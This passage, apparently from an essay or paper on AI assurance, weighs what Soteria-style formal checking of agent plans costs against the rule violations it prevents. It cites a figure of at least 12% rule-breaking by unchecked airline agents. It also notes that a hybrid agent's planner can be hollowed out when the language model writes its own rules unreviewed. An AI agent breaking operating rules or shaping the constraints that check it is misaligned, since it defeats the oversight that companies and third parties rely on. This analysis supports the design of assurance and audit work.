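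$$(p - q)\,L > c$$

Soteria checks an agent's plans and tool calls against formal rules. In its airline tests, checking added about $0.48 per task, and the unchecked agent broke a rule in at least 12% of tasks. If the checks prevent all of these violations, they are worthwhile when a violation costs the company more than about $4. If a better model broke the rules in only one task in a thousand, that threshold would rise to $480. Counting the hours people spend writing the rules would raise both thresholds. As pure LLM agents improve, the commercial argument for a separate planner or verifier therefore weakens in everyday work and remains strong mainly where a single failure is very expensive.

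The calculation also includes only the company's own losses. When an agent harms a stranger, the company may pay nothing unless a law or contract makes it responsible. *Behavioural feasible set* suggests remedies through procurement standards, contractual rights over how a model is aligned, and organisations' ability to audit it. Such requirements could make assurance worth buying even when the market alone would not.

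Competition can also weaken a hybrid agent even if a company keeps the planner. The cheapest way to run the agent is to let the language model write the goal, action descriptions and rules without human review. The company could still truthfully say that a sound planner chooses every action, although those choices would depend entirely on what the language model wrote.
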